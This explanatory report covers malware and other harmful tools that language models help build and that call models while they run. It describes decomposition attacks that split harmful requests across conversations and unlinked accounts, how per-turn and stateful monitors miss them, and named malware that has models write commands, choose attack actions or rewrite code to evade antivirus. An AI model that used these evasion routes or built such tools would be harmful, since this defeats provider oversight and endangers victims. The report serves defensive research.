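# Harmful tools that models build which themselves call language models

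## What does it mean for a model to build a tool that calls a model?

A language model is a computer program that receives text and produces text in reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Computer code is also text, so a model can write software, and that software can send requests to a language model whenever it runs. For example, a shop owner might ask a model to write a program that collects customer reviews every night and sends them to a language model to be summarised. Once the program works, the owner can close the chat, and the program may keep sending requests for years.

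Harmful software can be built the same way. A model may write a program that drafts scam messages, sorts stolen files or monitors a government's critics, and the program may call a language model to do the reading and writing each time it runs. The evidence of harm is then split between the conversation that produced the program and the program's later requests, which may go to another account, another company or a model on the victim's own machine.

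The *builder model* writes the tool, and the *build conversation* is the exchange in which it does so, sometimes over several sessions. The *runtime model* is the model that the finished tool calls, and each request the tool sends it is a *runtime call*. The same model can be both the builder and the runtime model. The *deployer* is whoever puts the finished tool to use, not necessarily the person who asked for it.

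### Requests, keys, templates and checks

Software usually reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The company that serves the model through the API is the *provider*. In Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API*, the basic request contains little more than the model's name, a cap on the length of the reply and a list of messages. The reply contains the model's text, the reason it stopped and a count of input and output tokens, or word fragments. If the request is refused, the reply also identifies the policy category behind the refusal.

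Anthropic describes this interface as stateless. The model receives nothing from earlier requests unless the program sends it again, so continuing a conversation means resending the whole history each time. (A beta feature can hold a conversation on Anthropic's side, but it expires five minutes after the last request.) A tool that handles one item at a time has no history to send, so each call contains only its own instructions and data.

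The provider can still connect the calls, because every request comes with an *API key*, a secret string that identifies the account and determines who pays. OpenAI's *API Overview* says that usage counts towards a particular organisation and project, that each request has a unique ID, and that a revoked key stops working within a few seconds. But the key doesn't identify the person making the request. OpenAI warns in its key safety advice that anyone who takes a key from a badly designed app can make requests on the owner's behalf and run up charges.

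Most of the text in a tool's requests stays the same from call to call. This fixed part is the *prompt template*, a set of instructions stored in the tool with a gap where the code inserts new data each time.

The builder model may work in an ordinary chat, where the user copies the code out, or as a *coding agent*, a model that can open files, run commands, read the errors and try again with little supervision. Agents now do a large share of everyday programming. According to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) on the code-hosting site that month. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March.

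Providers check for misuse using *per-turn moderation*, which judges one request or reply at a time with little or no view of what came before or after. They also use *account-level monitoring*, which analyses many requests from one account, or from linked accounts, together. A model may also refuse a request without any outside check.

### One tool, from the first request to the ten-thousandth call

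Suppose the owner of an online kitchenware shop wants a nightly digest of customer reviews. She describes this to a builder model, which writes a short program. For each product, the program fetches the latest reviews, inserts them into a prompt template for a three-sentence summary, sends the completed prompt to a runtime model, and emails the reply to every address on a recipient list.

She tries the program on some invented reviews, pastes an error message back into the chat and gets a corrected version, which ends the build conversation. She then opens an account with a different provider, puts the new API key on the shop's server, enters the addresses of the two employees who order stock, and schedules the program for two in the morning. The shop sells 200 products, so the tool makes 200 calls a night, or 10,000 in 50 nights.

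| Step | Builder model's provider sees | Runtime model's provider sees | Shop owner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build conversation | The stated purpose, the code and the first version of the template | Nothing | Everything |
| Trial run | The error message and the correction | A few calls with invented reviews | Everything |
| Set-up on the server | Nothing | A new account and key | The key, the recipients and the schedule |
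| First nightly call | Nothing | One filled-in template, its reply, the account and the time | The summary and where it went |
| Ten-thousandth call | Nothing | One more such request, or 10,000 similar ones if it looks at the whole account | The same, if she still checks |

Only the owner can see the whole process. The builder model's provider knows what she said the program was for, but not whether she ever ran it on real reviews. The runtime model's provider has the reviews and the summaries but not the recipient list, because the shop's server sends the email after the call ends. If one company served both models, it would have both sets of records, but they might be under separate accounts, and someone would still have to connect them.

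An intermediary can also observe the requests. If the owner had used Lovable, a service that builds and hosts web apps from a written description, Lovable would have recorded the model, cost, time and status of every request. With one setting on, Lovable also stores the text of requests and replies for 90 days, after removing passwords and other secrets. That setting is on by default for its cheaper plans and off by default for business customers.

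### The same code with another template

Now suppose the owner rewrites the template to ask for a hostile message to people who leave bad reviews, and replaces the two employees on the recipient list with the customers who gave her one star. The program's code hasn't changed. It still fetches reviews, fills the gap in the template, calls the model and sends the email, but every customer on the list now receives 200 abusive messages a night.

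The build conversation for this tool could match the earlier one word for word, since she made both changes after the conversation ended. To prevent the harassment at that stage, the builder model would have had to refuse to build the review summariser as well. The template and the recipient list distinguish the two tools. The runtime model's provider receives the template with every call, so it could detect an open request for abuse but might miss a milder wording. Neither provider receives the recipient list, which turns a batch of rude drafts into a campaign against particular people.

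Real tools also keep their goal separate from the rest of the tool. PROMPTSPY, Android malware that calls Google's Gemini, combines a fixed prompt with a goal supplied by a separate routine, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

This argument has limits. If a program copies the saved passwords from a computer and sends them to a stranger, a reviewer can form a fair opinion from the code alone, whatever the template contains. The code is least informative when the harm consists of text, because a program that writes a legitimate newsletter needs the same loop as one that writes threats.

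### Written by a model, calling a model, or both

Press reports often use "AI malware" for both malicious software that a model helped to write and malicious software that calls a model while it runs. A program can have either property, both or neither. In this report, *LLM-enabled malware* means only malicious software that calls a large language model (LLM) while it runs.

CANFAIL, which Google Threat Intelligence Group found in Russia-linked operations against Ukrainian organisations, shows signs that a model helped write it. Its source code contains blocks that do nothing, apparently as camouflage, and explanatory comments like those language models produce. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a Russian-speaking developer used ChatGPT to improve Windows malware, making one small change per account and then abandoning the account. OpenAI lists many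 of the finished malware's functions, but calling a model is not among them.

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) provides a named example of software with both properties. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably of Chinese origin, that were promoting and working on a tool for monitoring social media posts, including calls to attend human rights protests. One user had ChatGPT debug and modify code that appeared to run the tool. The model named most often in that code was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. ChatGPT was therefore a builder model, and Llama was the intended runtime model. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had deployed the code.

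| | Calls no model while it runs | Calls a model while it runs |
|---|---|---|
| **No known help from a model in writing it** | WannaCry, the ransomware worm of 2017 | PROMPTSPY |
| **A model wrote or changed part of it** | CANFAIL | The monitoring tool in "Peer Review" |

This report covers the lower right-hand cell of the table. The cell's boundaries are less clear than the table suggests, especially the one between the rows. PROMPTSPY is in the upper row only because Google does not say how it was written, and a model may well have helped. "Peer Review" is in the lower row because ChatGPT helped edit and debug the tool, though OpenAI does not claim that ChatGPT wrote it from scratch. Agents now draft so much ordinary code that the absence of any known help from a model is weak evidence that there was none.

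### Most such software is legitimate

GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* counts more than 1.1 million public repositories that use LLM software development kits, the libraries through which programs call language models. The figure leaves out private code and does not sort projects by purpose, but it shows how common it is for programs to call models. A defender who treated every such call as a sign of malware would mostly flag harmless programs, such as customer-service bots and homework helpers.

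Combining the two stages no longer takes programming skill. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude* announced that Claude could write small apps that call Claude. Early users made tutoring tools, games with characters that remember conversations, and apps that answer questions about an uploaded spreadsheet. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison published Claude's instructions for this feature, which include the nickname "Claude in Claude". In that version, the app sent a single prompt with each call.

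Other companies sell much the same thing. In Google's AI Studio, a user describes an app and a coding agent writes it, installs the software packages it needs and sets it up with the user's Gemini key. Google also reviews the apps automatically and removes those that break its rules, including rules against malware, phishing and harassment. The review doesn't cover apps that users download and host elsewhere, though if those apps still call Gemini, Google continues to receive the calls they make at runtime.

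### Differences that matter later

Tools with the same two-stage structure can differ in ways that decide who is able to notice a problem.

The builder and runtime models may come from one provider or from two. Anthropic provides both for Claude's apps. Lovable tells customers that the models available inside their apps are not the ones that write the code, and it offers runtime models from several companies. When the providers differ, each holds only part of the record, and neither has a routine way to find out that the other part exists.

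The runtime model may also run locally, without a provider. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own hardware. The code in "Peer Review" was set up to run one such model, Llama, through Ollama, a program for running models locally. A local model needs no API key, and no company receives the runtime calls. The remaining evidence is the build conversation, if a hosted model took part in it, and any traces the tool leaves on computers and networks.

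Who pays for the calls also varies. An app deployed from Google's AI Studio uses its owner's key for all of its users' calls. With Claude's apps, according to Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?*, each user signs in and the usage counts against that user's plan, so one app's calls are spread across its users' accounts. Replit, another app-building service, manages the credentials with the model providers and bills its customers itself. A *reseller*, also known as a proxy or relay, similarly forwards many customers' requests under its own accounts, so the provider sees the reseller instead of the customer.

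The person who pays for a tool's model calls may not have agreed to do so. *LLMjacking* is the use of a model at someone else's expense, through stolen keys or cloud credentials. *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims' OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the malware framework NIK C2 can fall back on its victims' OpenAI keys. (C2 is short for *command and control*, the channel through which malware on a victim's machine receives its instructions.) In such a case, the first account an investigator finds belongs to a victim.

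Finally, tools differ in whether a person or the model chooses the next action. In the review summariser, a person fixed the order of steps in advance and the model only supplies wording, so anyone who reads the code knows what the program can do. In other tools, the model's reply determines the next step. CLOSEDQUORUM, the subject of TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), queries four models before it selects an action. The code of such a tool contains the possible actions but not their order, so the tool is harder to judge from a copy of the program. However, its runtime calls may reveal more than a request for a summary would, because a model can hardly choose a sensible next step without some description of the state of the victim's machine.

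## Why can checks on each conversation miss the harm?

The kitchenware shop's program became a harassment tool through changes that its owner made after the build conversation. The same thing can happen with tools whose makers intend harm from the start. The argument has four steps:

1. The harm that a tool does depends on its code, its configuration (the template, the recipient list and other settings), the data it receives and the scale at which it runs.
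2. A check on the build conversation covers the code, often in fragments, because developers tend to ask for software piece by piece. The deployer can add the rest later.
3. A check on a runtime call covers one filled-in template and one reply. It leaves out the other calls and whatever the program does with the reply.
4. Each check can therefore reach a reasonable verdict on the text in front of it while the tool as a whole does harm.

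Checks on each conversation can still catch some harm, because many people state a harmful purpose openly and some code reveals one by itself. But better classifiers help only if the evidence is in the text they read. If a newsletter editor and a scammer send the same request for a function that emails a list of people, even a perfect classifier has to give both requests the same score.

### A malware developer who asked for parts

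OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used several ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious software, so the developer mostly asked for components, such as code that reads passwords stored in a browser or uploads files through a Telegram bot. Password managers and backup programs need similar code. OpenAI calls some of these outputs "not inherently malicious" and thinks the developer probably assembled them into malware elsewhere, but it could not verify what happened outside its platform.

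The clues OpenAI reported came from outside any single request. The developer returned to the same code across conversations, which suggested a continuing project. The people behind the accounts also posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. OpenAI's full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone, where a request to translate text or modify code could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour.

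The case is evidence only about the build stage, since OpenAI does not report that the malware called a model. And because OpenAI caught this case, we can't use it to estimate how many similar developers go unnoticed.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that someone builds a harmful tool with eight requests, and that a per-turn check has an independent 2% chance of flagging each one. The chance of no flags is 0.98^8, or about 85%, so the check flags at least one request in about 15% of such builds. Even then, the developer may lose only one of the eight components. An honest developer who asked for the same components would also set off the check about 15% of the time.

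The finished tool then sends 20,000 runtime messages. The check flags each with a probability of 0.1%, so it flags about 20. If the provider blocks those messages and does nothing else, about 99.9% still get through.

The provider can learn much more from the same flags by counting them for each account. Suppose an ordinary program also sends 20,000 messages, but the check flags only 0.01% of them, or about 2. A single flag is weak evidence of which account is harmful, but the two accounts' totals are far apart. The table shows what happens if a human reviews every account with ten or more flags.

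| Account | Messages | Chance of a flag per message | Expected flags | Chance of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tool | 20,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 99.5% |
| Ordinary program | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Harmful tool spread over 20 accounts (figures for each account) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | About 1 in 9 million |

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) applies a similar method to real data from a platform with drivers and merchants, where one warning sign was right only 16% of the time. Acting on it directly would have produced more than 20,000 alerts in a day. When the researchers combined the signals from users connected to the same driver or merchant, more than 91% of the alerts were correct.

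The example assumes that flags are independent, which is unlikely because a tool's runtime messages share a template. Depending on the template's wording, the check may flag nearly every call or none at all, and if it flags none, the provider has no flags to count.

The last row of the table shows another weakness, and real operations have spread their traffic across accounts more thinly than in that row. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material for their own models. At the rate in the example, each account's roughly 670 exchanges would produce less than one flag. Still, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of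 data harvested by around 90 to 99%.

### Experiments with split tasks

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested how much a person can gain by dividing a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that seldom refuses. In one test, the goal was to write a working program with a deliberate security hole, and GPT-4 judged the results in 300 cases. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in about 3% of cases at best. Together they succeeded in 43%. Claude had received only ordinary programming questions, so it had nothing to refuse. Mistral 7B, a weak model that could already do some of the work, benefited less from Claude's help, going from 24% alone to 50%.

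*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used harder questions, which weak models got wrong and safety-trained models refused. On 50 multiple-choice biology questions, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split up the questions and assembled GPT-5's answers, the score rose to 50.6%. Splitting hardly helped with o3-mini, which already answered 78% of the questions directly, so the technique is most effective against the models that refuse most often.

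Splitting a harmful request into parts also seems to work better across conversations than within one. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, asked nine models for the components of a phishing kit and of an incendiary device, either in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. Across 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% with a single prompt, 26% over several turns, and 37.4% in separate sessions. A run counted as a success if it produced half of the required capability, so the rates don't show how often models produced a finished weapon or kit. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

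Models can miss the combined purpose of several tasks even when they see all of them. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested nine coding agents on sequences of three routine engineering tasks that together created a security hole in a web application. The agents produced exploitable code in 53% to 86% of the 199 sequences and refused only twice in total. Four of the agents were also asked directly for the same holes, and they produced vulnerable code at most 20.4% of the time. Keeping all three tasks in one conversation closed only about half of the gap between split and direct requests.

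The harm in that experiment was in the code, so a reviewer could find it by reading the combined changes. AI reviewers doing an ordinary review approved about a quarter of the confirmed holes. When Steinberg and Gal told five of the reviewers to think like attackers, those five missed between 3% and 17.6% of the holes. Reviewing the code would help less with the shop's harassment tool, because its code is harmless.

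### Monitors that keep a record

If one request contains too little evidence of harm, a monitor can consider it together with earlier ones. Researchers call a monitor that keeps a record of earlier requests *stateful*. Stateful monitors differ mainly in which requests they group together.

In a 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a language model judge them together. This improved detection, but users who mixed in many harmless prompts could still raise the false alarm rate.

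Isak and Dressman tracked what users had obtained rather than what they said they wanted. Experts first listed the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model marked which components the replies had supplied, and the marks accumulated under the user's ID. The system flagged a user who had enough components for any one attack. Harmless sessions cannot erase a mark, so padding the history with them does little to hide an attack. However, the method finds only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components. It would also be less effective against tools whose harm is in the template.

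*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups similar requests from different accounts. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score. Once a group has enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. This slow step is rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay. Six testers with full knowledge of the system attacked it for two months, and the team fixed weaknesses they found. The system also caught ordinary attempts to get round safeguards, because attackers reused variations of the same attempt under different accounts.

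In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to retrieve earlier questions that serve the same hidden goal as a new question, even if their topics look unrelated. A classifier then evaluates the new question together with the retrieved ones.

The table compares monitors with and without this wider view. *Recall* is the share of attacks that a monitor catches. *AUC* is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

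| Study | What the monitor combines | Measure | Narrow view | Wider view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 benchmark | One user's most suspicious prompts | AUC, with Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Isak and Dressman | Components obtained under one user ID | Recall | 44.6% | 75.0% |
| Brown and colleagues, 2026 monitor | Similar requests from many accounts | Recall, with 1.47% of harmless conversations wrongly refused | 55% | 65.8% |
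| Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* | Everything so far in one conversation | AUC, with Gemma 4 as monitor | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The wider view helped in every case, but the rows are not comparable with one another. The high score for single messages in the last row does not necessarily count against the argument, because that test measured something different from the 2025 benchmark, where an off-the-shelf detector managed an AUC of only 0.60 on single prompts. Pramod and colleagues had their monitor judge an agent's actions, and in their simulated conversations the agent carried out the harmful task itself, for example by emailing stolen passwords to an attacker. Brown and colleagues tested questions alone. A build conversation is usually closer to Brown's test, because the harmful act happens later and somewhere else.

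Catching an attack at the right moment was also hard. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 set-ups and checked whether the first alarm came after the agent's first harmful step but before the attacker's goal was complete. On split tasks, the best set-up they ran on Gemma 4 did this only half the time, and most of the mistimed alarms came too early. Many monitors also raised alarms about requests that the model then refused.

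False alarms become a serious problem at a provider's scale. The 2026 monitor wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations in the setting shown above. At that rate, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse 14,700 of them. The test had 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and real traffic probably has far more. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrowed as the number of harmless conversations grew.

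### When nothing connects the accounts

All of these monitors need some sign that requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what a provider can do without one. Three new accounts might each ask for a different harmless component. They may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers. The provider's records could be identical in both cases, so any monitor that relies on them, however intelligent, must treat the cases alike.

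Sun and colleagues calculated the cost of this uncertainty. Suppose that attackers get one attempt at each component, and that nothing distinguishes their requests from other people's requests for the same components. The lowest attack success rate that any monitor can then guarantee is

1 − B/D

where B is the expected number of harmless requests that the monitor blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In one of their test sets, with 91 harmful tasks and 365 harmless requests, D is 91. A provider willing to block 1% of the harmless requests would leave attackers with a success rate of about 96%. To stop them completely, it would have to block 25%.

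Checks work better if harmless users return through familiar accounts while attackers use new ones. They could then stop every attack at the first attempt while blocking about 0.8% of harmless requests. But retries remove most of this advantage. If checks may block at most 1% of harmless requests, attackers would succeed 37% of the time with two attempts per component and 92% of the time with sixteen.

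Practical monitors did worse than these ideal ones. Sun and colleagues allowed each policy to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same components and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task new to the monitors, every policy within those limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them by the second. One of the systems was *TwinGate* (2026), an earlier defence by some of the same researchers for traffic without user identities. It blocked nothing when it kept to both limits.

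These results come from synthetic programming tasks and constructed traffic, so they do not show how often real attackers can keep their requests from being linked. They also don't contradict the success of the 2026 monitor. That monitor worked because the pieces of an attack resembled one another enough to group, whereas Sun and colleagues matched every attack request with harmless requests for the same thing. They conclude that a provider in this position needs better evidence or tighter limits, such as payment details that link accounts, a real cost for opening new ones, or control over how people use the outputs.

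### Do checks on runtime calls close the gap?

The finished tool has to call a model, and if a provider hosts that model, the provider can moderate every call. Failing to catch a harmful tool while it is being built might therefore seem to matter only until the tool first runs.

This is right when the text of a call reveals the harm and the provider checks it, as with the shop owner's open request for abuse. Repetition then helps the provider, because the tool sends the same incriminating template thousands of times.

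Checks on each conversation can miss the harm when each call looks ordinary. For example, a program might have a model write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, then send it to a thousand people who owe nothing. The provider may never see the list of recipients. Monitoring the whole account may reveal the volume, but many honest businesses also send thousands of reminders. In other tools, the code does the damage and the model has a minor role, such as sorting files that the program has already stolen. If the model runs on the deployer's own hardware, no provider receives the calls.

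Even when the provider of the model that a tool calls detects the misuse, blocks the calls and closes the account, it does not learn which conversation produced the tool. The deployer still has the code and can connect it to another model. The provider of the model that built the tool may never hear about the block, so the account used to build it can stay open and be used to build another.

OpenAI reports that it banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing messages and malware development. The users had also looked into automating more of the work with DeepSeek, apparently so that a program could find targets on the web and write to each of them. OpenAI could see only the planning, and could not confirm whether they went ahead or, if they did, which model they used. In the same report, OpenAI says it connected an influence operation exposed by Anthropic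 to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before, but only because Anthropic had published its findings.

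## What malware of this kind has been found?

Since 2025, researchers have described at least eleven pieces of malware that call a language model while they run. The table lists eight of them. There is good evidence that real attackers have used two of the eight, LAMEHUG and NIK C2, but not the other six. Nobody has shown that a model wrote any of the eight, so almost everything known about these tools concerns the calls they make to models while running.

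The runtime model can do four jobs:

- **Writing code on demand.** The malware stores a request in plain language, and the model replies with code or commands for the malware to run.
- **Rewriting the malware's own code**, so that antivirus software is less likely to recognise the next copy.
- **Choosing the next action**, usually from a fixed set of options.
- **Analysing stolen data**, to find what is worth using or selling.

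| Malware | Found or reported | Runtime model | Main job | Seen in real use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | September 2025, but possibly the oldest | OpenAI's GPT-4 | Writes code | No evidence |
| LAMEHUG, or PROMPTSTEAL | June 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face | Writes commands | Yes, against Ukraine |
| PROMPTFLUX | June 2025 | Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rewrites the malware | No, still in testing |
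| PromptLock | August 2025 | gpt-oss, on the researchers' own server | Writes code, chooses actions, sorts files | No, a university prototype |
| HONESTCUE | September 2025 | Google's Gemini | Writes code | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | By May 2026 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chooses actions | Unclear |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | September 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | Chooses actions | Not confirmed |
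| NIK C2 | October 2026 | An OpenAI model of the operator's choice | Analyses stolen data | Yes, samples and a live server |

### Code written on demand

MalTerminal is a Windows program that calls GPT-4. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, in *LABScon25 Replay*, call it potentially the earliest known LLM-enabled malware. They found it by searching a large malware collection for stored prompts and API keys. According to Çıtak (2025), in *Sentinelone finds malterminal malware using OpenAI GPT-4*, whoever runs it picks a type of attack from a menu, and GPT-4 writes the code. The choices include ransomware and a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone deployed MalTerminal and says it could be a proof of concept or a tool for security testers.

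LAMEHUG is a more serious case because hackers backed by the Russian government used it. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified it in attacks on Ukraine by one such group, APT28. Google calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, while Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, named it LAMEHUG. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

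Victims received LAMEHUG as an email attachment disguised as an AI image generator. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes a sample that accepted the user's prompts and generated images through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. A second thread queried a language model in the background, and the disguise provided an innocent explanation for the program's connections to Hugging Face.

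While running, LAMEHUG called Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It sent the model fixed requests for two sets of Windows commands. One set collected details of the computer and its network, and the other copied the user's documents into a single folder. LAMEHUG ran the returned commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers' server.

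Google thinks LAMEHUG probably used stolen Hugging Face tokens, which work like API keys. Revoking a token would have stopped the samples that contained it from calling the model, but Google does not report that anything ended the operation. Google found newer samples with added obfuscation and a different command-and-control method, so the developers were still working on the malware.

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built PromptLock, the prototype described in *Ransomware 3.0*, at New York University to test whether a model could run a whole ransomware attack without a human operator. The program contains stored prompts, an interpreter for the programming language Lua, and code for uploading stolen files in case the model's script fails. It has no finished code for encrypting or destroying files. At each stage, the program requests a Lua script from the model, runs it in memory and sends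 the log back to the model for checking. If the script failed, the program requests a corrected one. The model also picks out sensitive files, decides whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and writes the ransom note.

The team ran two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on its own server, partly because commercial providers would have blocked the requests or suspended the account. The researchers tested three machines: a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They used ten sets of files for each machine, and each set had ten sensitive files hidden among a few hundred harmless ones.

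On average, the larger model identified 69% of the sensitive files and the smaller one 63%. The larger model then often refused to write code to read the files' contents, and that step succeeded in 10% to 40% of its runs, depending on the machine, compared with 90% to 100% for the smaller model. But a refusal did not stop the attack. In one recorded run, the program still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files, and the refusal only made the ransom note less personal. The smaller model refused less often but made more coding mistakes. Its encryption script ran successfully eight times but implemented the cipher correctly in only one of them.

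Raz and colleagues say they never deployed PromptLock's output outside controlled tests, but security companies came across the malware anyway. SonicWall describes a PromptLock sample that requests Lua scripts from gpt-oss-20b, and Google listed PromptLock as an experimental proof of concept among the malware it detected in 2025. Cyber Security News later identified it as a research project. The prototype doesn't cover how ransomware gets into a network, spreads through it or evades security software, so it shows that a model can produce parts of an attack, but not that the attack would work against a defended company.

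### PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE and a confusion between them

PROMPTFLUX used a model to rewrite its own code. Google Threat Intelligence Group found it in June 2025 and described it that November. It is a dropper, a program meant to install other software, written in the Windows scripting language VBScript. It used an API key stored in its code to request new code from Gemini that would help it evade antivirus software. One variant contained instructions for Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour. Each new copy was to keep the key and the instructions so that it could be rewritten in turn.

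PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. Its developer had switched off the self-update function in one version and included a limit on calls to Gemini. Google concluded that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it, and used what it had learned to strengthen Gemini and the classifiers that check requests.

HONESTCUE also calls Gemini, but it doesn't change its own code. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that HONESTCUE requests C# source code for its second stage, then compiles and runs that code in memory. The second stage downloads and starts another piece of malware. Google judged that the stored prompts were unlikely to look malicious out of context, since many installers also download a file and open it.

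One of HONESTCUE's prompts requests only a program that prints a greeting, which suggests that the developer was still testing. Google also suspected that HONESTCUE came from a single developer or a small group still at the proof-of-concept stage. Google's report describes no victims and no action taken specifically against HONESTCUE.

Google Threat Intelligence Group contradicted this account in its next report, in May 2026, which says that HONESTCUE requests VBScript obfuscation techniques from Gemini in order to modify itself. The February report had named C# instead of VBScript and had said that HONESTCUE does not use the model to update itself. The May sentence is probably an editing error. Its wording nearly matches the November 2025 description of PROMPTFLUX, and a table in the May report classes HONESTCUE as generating payloads and PROMPTFLUX as modifying itself, consistent with the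 earlier reports. Google's evidence supports only one self-modifying family, PROMPTFLUX.

### Choosing the next action: PROMPTSPY

The security company ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Gemini to operate the phone's screen. The malware turns the visible buttons and menus into structured text and sends it to Gemini with a goal. Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and its coordinates, and the malware performs the gesture. Early reports described one goal, pinning the malicious app in the list of recent apps so that it would keep running. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the malware could pursue others.

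Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY. In May 2026 it found no apps containing the malware on Google Play, and Android's built-in protection blocked the known versions. Google doesn't identify any victims in its account. Much of PROMPTSPY works without the model. For example, ordinary code places an invisible layer over the uninstall button so that the victim's taps have no effect.

x47.c, a more recent botnet (a network of infected computers under one attacker's control), uses a model for a similar purpose. It has xAI's model Grok choose from predefined actions that keep the malware on an infected computer, according to *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026).

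### CLOSEDQUORUM: four models and a vote

In most C2 systems, a person decides what the malware does next and sends the order through a server. CLOSEDQUORUM replaces both the server and the person with commercial language models. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, published by the security research group Cisco Talos, describes it as the first publicly documented Windows implant to work this way. (An implant is malware that stays on a machine for later use.) Its purpose is to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The program repeats a loop:

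1. It queries up to four models in turn: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini.
2. Each model's reply names an action and counts as one vote.
3. The action with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, DeepSeek's choice wins.
4. The program runs its function for the winning action.

Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists the malware's options, which include "steal", which starts three theft functions at once, and "persist", which keeps the malware on the machine. "Inject" generates malicious code and hides it inside another running program. The sample that Talos analysed had no code for a fourth option, "move".

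The tie rule gives DeepSeek's answer more weight than the other models' answers. When all four models reply, DeepSeek's action loses only if no other model returns it and at least two return the same alternative. For example, the program steals if DeepSeek and one other model return "steal" and the other two return "persist".

Using four providers also protects the attacker against failures. If one or two models refuse or do not respond, the others can still produce a decision. If all of them fail, the program falls back on a default answer that matches none of its functions, so it waits and tries again. If one provider closes the attacker's account, the program loses one vote, but it can still produce decisions until every provider in use has done the same.

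Talos established all this by reading the program's code. Development versions show that the developer could insert real API keys when compiling the program. But the publicly distributed sample had placeholder keys and a dummy webhook (a web address to which a program posts data), so Talos did not see the whole system run. Traces in the file link the developer to posts on criminal forums since 2025 about carding, the trade in stolen payment cards. This makes a criminal purpose plausible, but Talos couldn't confirm that anyone had deployed CLOSEDQUORUM.

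### NIK C2: requests from the victim's own address

A human makes the decisions when using NIK C2, which has two parts, an implant on the victim's Windows computer and a control panel for the attacker. According to *NIK C2*, another Talos report (Raghuprasad, 2026), the attacker uses the panel to send the implant a prompt and a choice of model. The implant builds the request, sends it to OpenAI, waits up to 60 seconds for the answer, and returns the text to the panel. The attacker can therefore have a model go through stolen passwords or recorded keystrokes while the break-in is still under way.

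The request comes from the victim's computer, so OpenAI receives it from the victim's network address, whichever key the attacker uses. Someone monitoring the victim's network would see one of its computers contacting OpenAI, as many computers now do.

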